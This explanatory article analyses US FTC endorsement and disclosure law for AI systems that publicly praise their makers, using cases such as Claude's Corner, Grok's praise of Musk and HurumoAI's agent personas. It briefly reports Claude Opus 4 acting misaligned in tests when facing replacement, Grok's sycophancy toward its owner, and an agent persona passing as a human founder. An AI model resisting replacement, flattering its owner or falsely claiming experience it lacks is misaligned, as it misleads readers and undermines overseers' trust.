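# Disclosure Rules for AI Agents That Publicly Promote the Companies That Made Them

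## What does it mean for an AI system to speak publicly for its maker?

Some AI systems now publish writing under their own names. A language model may have a newsletter, a chatbot may answer strangers on a social network, and an AI agent (software that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email or running an account) may post about the business that runs it. Some of this writing is first-person advocacy, which is public text in an AI system's own voice that favours its developer, its operator, or the products of either. The developer is the company that built the system. The operator is the person or company that runs the system and its accounts, and may also be the developer.

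Advertising law has dealt with a human version of this problem for decades. When an athlete praises a watch without mentioning the fee, or an employee posts a glowing review of the employer's product, readers give the praise more weight than they would if they knew of the tie. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere expect speakers and sellers to disclose such ties. When the speaker is an AI system, readers may need to be told both that it is one (machine disclosure) and which company is behind the message (sponsor disclosure). Lawmakers wrote most of the existing rules with human speakers in mind, so applying them to machines often takes some inference.

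### Claude's Corner

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, gave one of them, Claude Opus 3, a newsletter called Claude's Corner on the publishing platform Substack. Anthropic had released the model in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. The company planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months.

The idea for the newsletter came partly from the model's output and partly from the company. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that staff hold "retirement interviews" with a model before withdrawing it, asking for its perspective and preferences. Opus 3's answers expressed an interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside its usual replies to users. Staff then suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company describes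 the newsletter as a response to Opus 3's request. That is fair as a description of the wish for a channel, but Anthropic proposed the blog. The company also concedes that interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, because the context of the conversation and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

Anthropic controls nearly every step between the model and the reader. Its staff choose the prompts and background material in what the company calls a collaborative experiment with the model. The options ranged from very minimal prompting to supplying past essays, news or updates about Anthropic. Staff review each essay before publication and post it by hand. They promised not to edit the essays and to keep a high bar for vetoing them. Anthropic states that Opus 3 does not speak on its behalf and that it does not necessarily endorse what the model writes. Engadget's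 *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026) treats that disclaimer as going naturally with the promise not to edit.

The disclaimer identifies whose opinions the essays express, but it doesn't reduce the company's influence over which opinions reach the public. The company still picks the prompt, reads the result and can refuse to publish it. The choice of background material may matter most, because a model that receives updates about Anthropic as context is more likely to write about Anthropic, even if nobody asks it to.

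Claude's first essay contains no sales pitch. According to Engadget, Claude introduces itself, acknowledges the "extraordinary" opportunity its creator has given it, and then discusses what retirement means for an AI and whether it has any genuine sentience, without reminding readers to subscribe. Thanking its creator is still a small piece of first-person advocacy.

Anthropic presents the newsletter as an attempt to take a model's preferences seriously. The company says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, but considers acting on their preferences worthwhile, at least when doing so requires few resources. A gentler retirement may also reduce safety risks if models behave worse when shutdown looks threatening. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, a later model,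 behaved in misaligned ways in fictional test scenarios when it faced replacement by a successor.

The same article presents the case for reading the newsletter as marketing. On this view, a company that talks officially about a model's wellbeing and gives it a newsletter encourages vulnerable people to believe that chatbots are conscious, and gains publicity from doing so. People can become strongly attached to a model. The Decoder notes that more than 20,000 people signed petitions against OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. Anthropic's announcement also has a commercial side. It describes Opus 3 as beloved by many users and says that the model remains available to every paying subscriber of claude.ai and, on request, to developers, so readers of the newsletter can pay to use the model that writes it.

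The Decoder offers no evidence that Anthropic set out to advertise, and a company can act from real concern for a model while also welcoming the attention. The motive matters less for disclosure than it may seem, because US deception law, as set out below, depends mainly on the message and its likely effect on the audience.

### A company blog, a chatbot's replies and a start-up's agents

Anthropic had tried a blog under Claude's name once before. Claude Explains ran on the company's website in 2025, with posts mostly about coding and practical uses of Claude. Its homepage said "Claude is writing on every topic under the sun", but according to Tom's Guide's *I just read Claude's new blog*, subject experts and editors fact-checked Claude's drafts, restructured them and added examples.

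Mousicos (2025), in *Anthropic Discontinues Blog from AI Chatbot Claude*, traced readers' confusion about who wrote the posts to the homepage wording, and reported that more than 24 websites were linking to the posts when Anthropic took the blog down in June 2025. A spokesperson acknowledged a promotional purpose, telling Futurism that the blog had been a "pilot" and that the company was exploring ways to combine users' requests for tips with "some marketing goals".

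The label misleadingly credited Claude with work that people had done, whereas disclosure debates usually concern machines that pass for people. The blog was also a demonstration of how well the company's product could write, so a reader deciding whether to pay for Claude as a writing tool would have wanted to know how much the editors had changed.

The replies that Grok posted about Elon Musk in November 2025 raise a different difficulty because ordinary users prompted them. Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X and replies in public when a user tags it in a post, as The Daily Dot's *Second-hand embarrassment* describes. When users asked it to compare Musk with famous people, it repeatedly favored Musk. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* collected replies in which Grok picked him over the quarterback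 Peyton Manning in the 1998 NFL draft and said he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Another reply rated him above the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness", saying that he works 80 to 100 hours a week across SpaceX, Tesla and Neuralink.

Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick a model into output its developer does not want, had manipulated Grok into praising him. Some of the questions look like jokes at Grok's expense. Others were plain. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* gives the example of a user who asked for the greatest person in modern history and got Musk's name. Engadget also noted that the behaviour appeared within days of an update to version 4.1 of the model. That timing suggests a change in the software, but it does not show what the change was or whether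 anyone intended it. xAI apparently deleted many of the posts. When Engadget asked why, the company replied only with an insult to the press.

xAI had met a related problem four months earlier. In July 2025 users found Grok 4 consulting Musk's public statements before answering questions of opinion. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said that this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI. It revised the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, to require that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An instruction of that kind is some evidence against a deliberate campaign. It is equally evidence that the company knew its model tended to lean towards its owner. Whether praise counts as sponsored when nobody asked for it is a hard question, and a later section takes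 it up.

The clearest case of AI agents working in promotion is HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff created in July 2025. He wanted to test a prediction, which he attributes to Sam Altman of OpenAI among others, that one person would soon be able to lead a billion-dollar company. In Wired's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, Ratliff explains that his two co-founders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, are AI agents he had already set up. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that agents also filled posts such as head of sales and marketing. The company built an app, and according to Scientific American its AI staff became very good at LinkedIn posts, a remark the magazine meant partly as criticism.

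Kyle Law is a machine persona, a named character with its own voice whose words come from software. It promoted HurumoAI on LinkedIn, where its posts drew regular engagement. TechStuff's *LinkedIn Loved This AI Agent. And Then They Banned It* recounts that LinkedIn invited the persona to speak to its marketing team and later banned the account because Kyle was not a real person. The ban enforced LinkedIn's requirement that members be people, regardless of whether the posts were true or readers knew who had paid for them. Ratliff documented the experiment on his podcast *Shell Game*. Its followers knew Kyle was a machine persona, but someone who came across a post in a LinkedIn feed saw mainly an ordinary human name and the title of a founder.

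By September 2026 agents were also writing directly to journalists. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, described messages sent to 404 Media, the technology news site where he works. One came from an agent named Kudzu and had the word "automated" in its subject line. Kudzu explained that its human creator had told it to earn money and that it had failed. A linked post listed $147.17 in computing costs and no earnings. Another sender introduced itself as Hatoshi, an AI agent running a record label for AI artists, and announced a debut album. A third agent had found that 404 Media's website did not block it, and offered to sell the site a $399 audit of which AI crawlers it does block.

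Some of these senders say they are machines, and for several that is the selling point. Koebler writes of emails "purporting" to come from agents, and recipients cannot easily check whether an agent sent the message on its own or a person wrote it for the novelty. He adds that more emails arrive under human names although an AI clearly wrote them. Recipients may never learn who operates some of the agents, which creates an enforcement problem.

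### Sorting the cases

Three questions distinguish these cases better than the technology does: whether the audience knows that the speaker is a machine, whether it knows which company is behind the speaker, and whether the message promotes anything. The answers below describe what a typical reader could tell, which is sometimes less than a careful reader could find out.

| Case | Does the audience know it is a machine? | Does it know the company? | Does the message promote anything? |
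|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Corner | Yes | Yes | Little directly; it may build goodwill for Anthropic and for a model still on sale |
| Claude Explains | Yes, though readers could not tell how much people had rewritten | Yes; the blog was on Anthropic's site | Yes; Anthropic spoke of "some marketing goals" |
| Grok's replies about Musk | Yes | Probably, though not every reader will connect Grok with Musk's own company | It praises the owner, not a product |
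| Kyle Law on LinkedIn | Doubtful for a reader who saw only the posts | Yes; HurumoAI | Yes; the start-up and its work |
| Agents writing to 404 Media | Sometimes | Sometimes; the message may give only a project's name | Usually; a product, a service or a request for coverage |

A good answer to one question does not make up for a poor answer to another. Kyle Law's LinkedIn posts named the company they promoted but lacked a machine label. Grok's readers know that a chatbot is replying to them, but they may not know about its connection to the man it praises, which is a reason to discount the praise. A rule that required only a machine label would have helped Kyle Law's readers but not Grok's.

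Readers may also know which company made an AI system without knowing how much control the company has over what it publishes. Readers of Claude's Corner can see that Anthropic made the author, but they learn only from the announcement that Anthropic also picks the prompts and can withhold an essay. Whether this should be disclosed beside every essay depends on how much it would change a reader's judgement, and US law has a standard for that.

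### The legal minimum in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US federal consumer protection laws. Its basic power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and has no exception for text that software produces. The prohibition applies to persons, partnerships and corporations, so the FTC would bring a complaint against a developer or an operator, not the model.

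The FTC set out its understanding of the word "deceptive" in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, and federal courts have largely followed it. The test has three parts:

- A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer.
- The FTC examines it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

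The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that any particular person was misled, so the dispute over Anthropic's motives for Claude's Corner has limited legal weight. Whether the essays were unlawful would depend on whether they misled reasonable readers about something that mattered to their purchases, not on whether Anthropic had good intentions or wanted publicity.

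Leaving out a fact can deceive, just as a false statement can, if what remains gives a reasonable reader the wrong idea. Silence about who is speaking or who is paying often misleads readers this way. If one reasonable meaning of a message is misleading, the company is responsible for it, even if other reasonable meanings are accurate. The FTC also warns in its 1983 statement that accurate text may not correct a false headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline. Claude Explains fits that pattern fairly well, because Anthropic described the editors' role accurately to reporters while the homepage gave visitors the impression that Claude was writing alone.

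There is a precedent for treating a demonstration of this kind as a claim about the product. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled on a television advertisement in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper softened by the company's shaving cream. The advertiser had actually used plexiglass with sand on it. The Court held that the undisclosed substitute was deceptive, even if the cream could do what the advertisement claimed, because viewers thought they were seeing proof. The same objection could be raised against a blog that shows off a model's writing after human editors have revised it. The analogy is imperfect, since many readers assume that a company edits its own blog, and the posts were also useful as advice.

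The reasonable-consumer standard helps some of the other speakers. Few people would take seriously a claim that Musk could beat Mike Tyson, and the law has long tolerated obvious exaggeration. If a company aims its message at a particular group, the FTC judges the message from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. Journalists are harder to mislead with a pitch than the general public because they deal with publicity for a living. The analysis changes if a journalist prints an agent's claims and ordinary readers then rely on them.

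Materiality is probably the hardest requirement to satisfy in these cases. The FTC presumes that express claims about a product are material, along with claims about cost, safety or how well a product works. Praise of an owner's physique is unlike any of those. It is less clear whether the fact that Kyle Law was software is material. A person thinking of doing business with HurumoAI might well care whether its co-founder was a real person, but someone who scrolled past a post on start-up life would have no decision to make.

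The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, usually known as the Endorsement Guides and last revised in 2023, give more specific advice on promotional messages. They cover messages that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser, a definition that is hard to apply to a model the advertiser built.

The Guides are administrative interpretations without the force of law. In them, the FTC explains how it reads Section 5 and what conduct may lead it to act. Departing from the Guides is not itself illegal, and the FTC must still show that the particular practice was deceptive under all three parts of the test. A trade regulation rule is stronger, because the FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly violates one. Advertisers still follow the Guides closely because they are the best available indication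 of what the agency will challenge.

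## When is a machine's praise for its maker an endorsement?

The FTC's advice on endorsements covers only messages that meet its definition of an endorsement. If an AI agent's praise for its developer meets the definition, the praise has to reflect an honest opinion or real experience, and the developer may have to disclose its tie to the agent. Praise outside the definition is the developer's own advertising, which is still subject to Section 5's ban on deception. The main difference is that readers can easily discount a company's praise of itself but may not think to discount praise from a speaker that seems to have views of its own.

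To test the definition, suppose a developer sells a coding tool that writes and corrects computer programs. The developer also runs an AI agent named Ada, which has its own social network account. Ada posts, "I have tried every coding tool, and my maker's is the best."

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a "promotional message for a product" that consumers would probably think reflects the views of "a party other than the sponsoring advertiser" (16 CFR 255.0(b)).

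FTC staff explain in their published answers to questions about the Guides that a promotional message has to come from a marketer or someone acting for one. A customer who buys a new dog food, likes it and posts about it has not endorsed it, because nobody can attribute the post to the manufacturer. The same review becomes an endorsement, even without payment, if the customer submits it to the manufacturer's website and the manufacturer features it on the homepage. The FTC rejected a commenter's argument that a film critic's words cannot be an endorsement unless the critic has a tie to the film's producer. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's praise for a coding tool becomes an endorsement once the tool's seller quotes it in an advertisement, even if the chatbot has no connection to the seller. Ada's post meets this part of the definition because the developer runs the account.

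The FTC's definition of "product" includes any service, brand, company or industry, as well as goods on sale. The FTC added "brand" in 2023. Ada could therefore endorse its developer without mentioning the coding tool, for instance by calling the developer the most trustworthy company in AI. The definition does not include a company's owner, so Grok's praise of Elon Musk's fitness fits it only if readers take it as praise for one of his companies or brands.

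The FTC then asks whether consumers are likely to believe that the message reflects the speaker's opinions, beliefs, findings or experiences. The speaker's actual views do not matter at this stage. In one of the FTC's examples, an actor hosts a long television advertisement for a home fitness machine and calls it the most effective one the actor has ever tried. That is an endorsement even if the actor is reading from a script, because viewers are likely to think that the actor means it. In a second version, the actor explains who designed the machine, which muscles it exercises and how to order it. That version is not an endorsement because nothing in it suggests a personal view. Whether a speaker is making an endorsement can therefore depend on the wording.

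A message can also endorse a product without explicitly recommending it. In one FTC example, a game developer pays a student to play its new game on a live stream, and the student's apparent enjoyment is enough to count as an endorsement. An agent that visibly relies on its developer's tool while it works in public might convey approval in a similar way.

Whether a machine's praise for its maker is an endorsement depends on whether readers see the machine as "a party other than the sponsoring advertiser". The praise can count even if the views are identical to the advertiser's, so agreement between Ada and the developer doesn't decide the question.

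### Speakers that only appear to exist

The FTC has already dealt with the objection that a fictional character cannot endorse anything. The problem arose with virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that post on social media as if they had lives of their own. One of the best known, Lil Miquela, pretended to be human until 2018, when the account announced that she was a robot. In *Does the FTC’s Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?* (2019), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought it fairly clear that payments to the people controlling a character counted as a tie to the advertiser. It could not tell whose experience with a product mattered, the character's or its creators', or how such an experience could reflect an honest belief. It also asked what would happen when these influencers became more autonomous.

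At that time the FTC had issued no guidance specifically on virtual influencers, although a spokesperson had told CNNMoney that advertisers should make sure people could identify the characters' posts as advertising. In *#IAMAROBOT*, Masteralexis, McKelvey and Statz (2021) asked whether it was time for the agency to rethink its approach. In May 2022 the FTC proposed changing the Guides to cover virtual influencers, which it described as "computer-generated fictional characters".

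The revised text defines the endorser as the party whose views the message appears to reflect, which "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". One commenter found the wording ambiguous and wanted the FTC to name virtual influencers if it meant them. In the notice that published the final text, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the agency denied that the wording was ambiguous or covered only virtual influencers. The wording also covers people who write fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements".

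After this change, an advertiser can no longer argue that a post falls outside the Guides because no real person is behind the name. A machine persona such as Kyle Law, with a human name and a founder's title, appears to be an individual in the ordinary sense. An agent that openly describes itself as software is a less certain case. It does not appear to be human, but readers may still see it as a distinct speaker, and the FTC has not explained whether "individual" covers such an agent.

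The revision also leaves open the question of the other party. A typical virtual influencer belongs to one company and promotes another's products, so there are two parties. The Guides' example of a "dog influencer", a dog with a social media account and many followers, also involves two parties. Posts that feature a dog food brand are endorsements if the manufacturer sent the owner a year's worth of coupons and asked for the coverage. The dog's opinion doesn't matter, because its owner is separate from the manufacturer. In Ada's case, the only people behind the account are the developer's own staff.

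### Spokesperson or separate voice?

The best argument for leaving Ada outside the definition comes from the FTC's Example 3, in which an announcer in an advertisement praises a drug company's pain remedy. Viewers know the announcer only as the company's spokesperson. The announcer does not claim to speak from experience or to give a personal opinion, and speaks "in the place of and on behalf of the drug company". The FTC does not treat the announcer's statements as an endorsement, because viewers take them as the company's own. A company's own AI can look like an even clearer case, since it has no career outside the company and follows instructions its developer wrote.

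In *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*, the lawyer Heather Nolan suggests that FTC staff guidance "arguably" leaves room to apply this reasoning to characters that brands create to talk about themselves. People know Barbie as part of her own brand, for example, so her praise for it conceals nothing. In an answer that partly supports Nolan, FTC staff say that no disclosure is necessary if an influencer obviously owns the brand they praise. They still call the message an endorsement, however, so it must be honest.

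CommPRO's opinion article *How AI Stealth Influencers Are Becoming Health Influencers* gives another reason to see the machine as the company's mouthpiece. A human spokesperson can turn down a job or refuse to read a line, but according to the article, AI endorsers do whatever their creators want. That overstates how precisely developers control what their models write, as xAI's trouble with Grok suggests. Still, an AI that cannot refuse to promote its maker is hard to describe as independent of the company.

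The argument for treating a machine's praise for its maker as an endorsement depends on how people see the speaker. In Example 4, a tire manufacturer hires a famous racing driver to deliver its advertising message. The driver never claims to be giving a personal view, but the FTC treats the message as an endorsement because consumers see the speaker primarily as a racing driver, and many would assume that the driver would not praise a tire without believing in it. Developers sometimes give their models a similar public standing. If Ada has published essays, expressed preferences and built a following among programmers, readers may see Ada primarily as a programmer with opinions rather than as a company's announcer.

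A speaker's dependence on the company does not rule out an endorsement. In another example, an employee of a robot manufacturer promotes the firm's new product on a discussion board without mentioning the job. The FTC treats these posts as endorsements, although the employer pays the writer's salary and could presumably order the posts. An employee has a mind apart from the employer's, and whether a model does is disputed, but the definition depends on what readers are likely to believe, and many people already talk to chatbots as if they had views.

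A developer's own statements can also weaken the spokesperson argument. Anthropic tells readers of Claude's Corner that the model does not speak on the company's behalf. That disclaimer may be accurate, and it makes the editorial arrangement clearer, but it contradicts Example 3's condition that the model speaks only for the company. A company that publishes such a disclaimer would struggle to make the spokesperson argument.

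Ada's post, as worded, probably counts as an endorsement. Example 3 protects speakers who do not claim experience or opinions of their own, and the FTC added the reference to experience in 2023. Ada claims experience ("I have tried") and gives an opinion based on it. The words "my maker's" reveal a connection, but they also present the maker as separate from Ada. Ada could avoid most of the problem by writing "Our coding tool now supports 30 programming languages", which resembles the fitness actor's list of features.

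Where a post appears could decide a close case. In *The Rise of Faceless Creators*, Jennifer Santos of the Center for Industry Self-Regulation, part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, considers people who make videos behind avatars or AI voices. In her view, a video that a brand commissions and posts only on its own website or in its paid advertising may not be an endorsement, because viewers see it as the brand's advertising. If the creator posts the same video on a personal channel, it almost certainly is one, even if the creator is computer-generated. The comparison is imperfect because these creators are separate businesses and Ada is not, but it suggests that readers are more likely to take a post on Ada's own account as Ada's opinion than the same sentence beneath the developer's logo.

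Some readers would take Ada for a mascot and the post for a joke. The FTC does not regard an obviously fictional scene as an endorsement, such as a commercial in which two unnamed shoppers chat about laundry detergent. It would probably treat a cartoon robot singing about its maker's software the same way. A plain first-person post about software is harder to dismiss as fiction when the software that wrote it could have used the product. There is little legal guidance on this. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026) finds no case directly on point even for the simpler question of whether an AI label corrects the impression that a realistic generated person has used a product.

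### What would make Ada's opinion honest?

If the post is an endorsement, section 255.1(a) of the Guides requires it to reflect "the honest opinions, findings, beliefs, or experience of the endorser". This test depends on whether the endorser actually has those opinions or experiences, not just on what readers believe about the speaker. Section 255.1(c) adds that an endorser whom an advertisement presents as a user of the product must have been one when giving the endorsement. FTC staff tell influencers that they can't talk about their experience with a product they haven't tried.

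A vice president at the National Advertising Division (NAD) doubts that a machine can ever satisfy that rule. The NAD is the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which reviews advertising claims and relies on voluntary compliance. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes the vice president as arguing that an avatar or virtual persona by its nature "cannot have used a product and experienced its benefits". The article is about AI-generated doctors and wellness influencers who recommend supplements. The argument clearly holds for supplements, because software has no body for them to affect.

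Laura Protzmann, an NAD attorney, applies the same principle to synthetic performers in *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (2026). She defines these as AI-generated or digitally created human characters that do not resemble a real person. She writes that such a performer cannot claim to be human or to speak from actual experience. Labelling the performer "AI-generated" would not help, because the claim would still be untrue.

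Unlike a vitamin, a coding tool is software that an AI agent may be able to run. The agent could install a rival's tool, give it a broken program and check whether the repaired version works. Suppose the developer has Ada test six coding tools on the same 50 tasks and keeps the records. Ada could then write, "I ran six coding tools on 50 tasks, and my maker's completed the most." This statement clearly falls under "findings" in section 255.1(a), so nobody has to decide whether Ada has experiences the way a person does.

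The NAD is mostly concerned with AI personas that pass as human. Protzmann identifies the core deception as the implied endorsement by a human being who does not exist. An agent that says it is software and reports tests it ran does not imply such an endorsement. The vice president's remark about any "virtual persona" is broader and would cover Ada if taken literally. The remark concerned supplements and was probably not meant to settle whether one program can test another, but the NAD has not publicly drawn that distinction, and a developer would be taking a risk by relying on it.

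An agent that can test software may not have done so. A language model can write "I have tried every coding tool" without having opened one, because people write sentences like it. In that case, the first half of Ada's post is a false statement of fact. It would probably be deceptive whether the FTC classed Ada as an endorser or a spokesperson, since a company may not invent a test when it speaks for itself either.

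The classification matters more for the second half of the post. When a company calls its own product "the best", the law may well treat the claim as exaggeration that nobody takes literally. An endorser who says the same thing is reporting an opinion and has to hold it. For Ada, that would mean at least that the developer had some basis for attributing the opinion to the agent, such as a comparison whose result the post reflects.

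The developer could not fix an empty claim by pointing to its engineers' tests. The 2023 definition partly answers Crowell & Moring's question about whose experience counts, because it makes the endorser the party whose views the message appears to reflect. "I have tried" appears to reflect Ada's experience, so section 255.1(a) requires Ada's experience. If engineers did the testing, the accurate sentence is "our engineers compared these tools".

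The standard is even higher if the developer presents Ada as an expert, and a coding agent that ranks coding tools may well look like one. Under section 255.3, an expert must examine the product about as thoroughly as someone with the claimed expertise normally would. If the endorsement implies a comparison with other products, the expert must have made that comparison. If the overall impression is that the product is superior, the expert must have found it superior. In one FTC example, the president of a house-cleaning service says the firm uses one cleanser instead of its leading competitors because of the cleanser's performance. The firm needs real experience with a reasonable number of leading brands, but not side-by-side tests. Ada's claim about "every coding tool" implies far more testing than that, and probably more than any tester could do.

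Even if Ada ran the tools, it would not be in the position of a customer. An NAD case about Shark vacuum cleaners shows part of the difference. The company had lent vacuums to consumers and collected their opinions. It argued that it did not have to disclose the loans because the testers did not expect to keep the machines. According to *NAD Decision Addresses Endorsements from Product Testers*, the NAD disagreed, reasoning that a buyer weighs a vacuum's cost and benefits against other models and may judge it differently from a borrower. Ada never pays for a subscription with its own money. It can report how many bugs a tool fixed, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the result was worth the price or whether a tired programmer would find the tool pleasant to use.

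The developer's control over Ada creates another problem. The FTC considers a manufacturer that pays real customers $20 each for positive reviews. These reviews are deceptive even if the customers disclose the payment, because the customers must praise the product to be paid. An instruction telling Ada always to rank its maker's tool first would have much the same effect, because Ada would rank it first whatever the tests found. Training can also bias a model towards its maker without any explicit instruction. This bias is harder to detect, and the Guides contain no example of it.

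An honest opinion may stop being honest over time. When an advertisement presents someone as a user, the advertiser may keep running it only while it has good reason to believe that the person still uses the product. For experts and celebrities, the advertiser also needs good reason to believe that they still hold the views, and may have to check again when the product or its competitors change. In one example, a paint company reformulates its paint and has to ask the contractor who recommended it whether the recommendation still stands. AI companies revise their products far more often than paint companies, and the developer may replace the model behind Ada as well. An old post can stay up if its date is clear, but a developer that reposts Ada's verdict after an update should have Ada run the comparison again.

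### An apparently neutral reviewer

Ada at least mentions its maker. A developer could instead launch an agent with a neutral name, give it a website and have it rank all the coding tools on the market, including the developer's own. Readers would have no reason to connect the reviewer with the developer.

The Guides include a close human equivalent, in which a trampoline manufacturer sets up a review website that appears to be run by an independent trampoline institute and reviews the manufacturer's trampolines alongside its competitors'. The FTC calls the website deceptive because it falsely appears to be independent, so the case against it does not depend on whether its reviews are accurate. The example originally described only an apparently independent website. The FTC reworded it to make the operator appear to be an institute after a commenter asked why the example was in the part of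 the Guides about organizations. The manufacturer cannot rely on the spokesperson argument either, because the site conceals the company's involvement and readers cannot tell that the company is speaking.

The FTC's *In the Matter of JS&A Group, Inc., et al* (1989) is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company involved. It prohibited the company from falsely claiming that anyone had independently investigated or evaluated a product, and from passing off a paid advertisement as an independent consumer or news program. A seller that secretly runs an "independent AI reviewer" would be making much the same false claim of independence.

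Naming the owner would not necessarily stop the reviewer's rankings from being misleading. In a related example, a headphone review site accepts money from manufacturers in return for higher rankings. The FTC considers disclosing the payments inadequate because they determine the order. A ranking method is also misleading if it favors sellers because of their relationship with the site's operator. That description fits an AI reviewer well if its instructions or tuning push its developer's tool up the list. The position is less clear if the model ranks the tool higher by accident, for example because its training data contained a lot of the developer's documentation. In one sense the relationship would still have raised the tool's ranking, though nobody decided that it should.

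Independence alone would not be enough. In its example of a car-parts maker that advertises approval from an "American Institute of Science", the FTC notes that even a genuine testing organization must have run valid tests that support the endorsement. An AI reviewer with no commercial ties could fail this requirement if it compiled its rankings from other people's reviews and presented them as its own findings.

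### An essay that sells nothing

The definition is hardest to apply when the machine writes about itself. Claude's first newsletter essay, about retirement and whether an AI can be sentient, recommends no product. FTC staff say that only an advertising message by or for a marketer can be an endorsement, and the essay does not look much like one.

The nearest guidance concerns native advertising, which is advertising made to look like the ordinary content around it. Quarles & Brady's *The FTC Issues Guidance on Native Advertising* describes an example from the FTC's staff guide for businesses. A shoe manufacturer, Winged Mercury, pays an online magazine to create an article on the 20 most beautiful places to take a vacation, and the magazine marks it "Presented By" Winged Mercury. The article is a form of advertising, but it needs no further disclosure because it neither mentions nor promotes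 the company's shoes. Dorsey & Whitney's *Going Native?* (2016) summarizes the lesson as "No Promotion, No Disclosure".

Unlike the vacation article, which has nothing to do with shoes, a model's essay about itself is about something its developer may be selling. The essay is also a sample of the product's work, and the FTC recognizes that demonstrations can be endorsements. A good sample may persuade someone to subscribe. But a sample mainly lets readers judge for themselves. It becomes an endorsement only if they take it to express approval of the product, and a reflection on being switched off expresses no such approval.

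A single sentence can be an endorsement. Because "product" includes a company, a model that thanks its developer for treating it well is arguably promoting that developer in its own voice. People who care about how companies treat AI systems might choose a chatbot because of such thanks. Claude's remark about its "extraordinary" opportunity is a mild example. One courteous phrase in an essay about something else probably doesn't make the whole essay a promotional message. A series of essays that repeatedly praised the developer's kindness would be harder to defend, especially if each one ended with a link to a subscription page.

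The FTC can regulate a company's advertisement even when it is written as an essay. In 1985 the R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company ran an essay-style advertisement about the findings of a large government-funded trial on reducing deaths from heart disease. The FTC accused Reynolds of making misleading claims about the study. The company argued that the piece was protected free speech, and an administrative law judge at the agency agreed. According to The Scientist's *FTC Action Requires Firms To Report Research Fairly In Ads*, Reynolds eventually settled without conceding any errors and promised not to misrepresent such studies again. The settlement reaffirmed the agency's right to regulate such advertisements as commercial speech.

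The Reynolds piece made factual claims that bore directly on whether to buy cigarettes. An essay in which a model wonders whether it is conscious makes no comparable claim about what the customer will get, unless the developer uses it to sell the chance to talk to a conscious being. The FTC acknowledges that it has jurisdiction only over commercial speech, and its staff add that it has none over political advertisements. If Ada wrote an essay urging voters to reject a law that its developer opposed, the essay could help the developer far more than a post about coding tools and still fall outside the Guides.

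## When must the tie be disclosed, and what makes a disclosure good enough?

Ada's post about its maker's coding tool probably counts as an endorsement, but not every endorsement needs a disclosure. Under Section 255.5 of the FTC's Endorsement Guides, speakers and sellers must disclose a "material connection" when "a significant minority of the audience" does not understand or expect it. A connection is material if it might affect the weight or credibility that people give the endorsement.

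Money is only one kind of material connection. The FTC also lists family and business relationships, free products, early access to a product and the chance of appearing on television. Ada's developer built Ada, runs its account and can rewrite its instructions, so it would be hard to argue that the tie is too slight to matter. Most disputes would be about whether readers already know of the tie.

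The FTC looks at the audience because Section 5 bans deception, and silence about a tie does not deceive people who already expect it. When the Guides were under revision, the group Consumer Reports argued that speakers should disclose every connection and that the new wording weakened the rule. The FTC replied that Section 5 does not allow it to require disclosure that broad.

Its standard example is a film star who praises a food product in a television commercial. The star doesn't have to disclose the payment, whether it is $1 million in cash or a royalty on each sale, because viewers ordinarily expect advertisers to pay celebrities. But viewers of a commercial for an anti-snoring product would expect the physician in it to receive an ordinary fee, not a percentage of sales or part of the company, so the commercial has to disclose either of those. If the company instead pays the physician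 to post about the product on social media, even the ordinary fee must be disclosed, because readers may expect an independent professional opinion.

The argument that a little-known AI agent needn't disclose its tie because everyone expects an AI system to speak well of its maker, just as everyone expects a film star to be paid, is weak. It could hold for a chatbot as famous as its company. When a commenter told the FTC that video game players know influencers get early access to games, the agency answered that this general knowledge is different from knowing what a particular influencer received for a particular game. Similarly, a reader may know that companies run AI agents without knowing that this agent belongs to the seller of the tool it promotes.

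In the Guides, the closest human parallel to Ada is the robot manufacturer's employee who posts on the discussion board. The FTC thinks that knowing about the job would probably affect how much weight other members give the posts, so the employee should disclose it.

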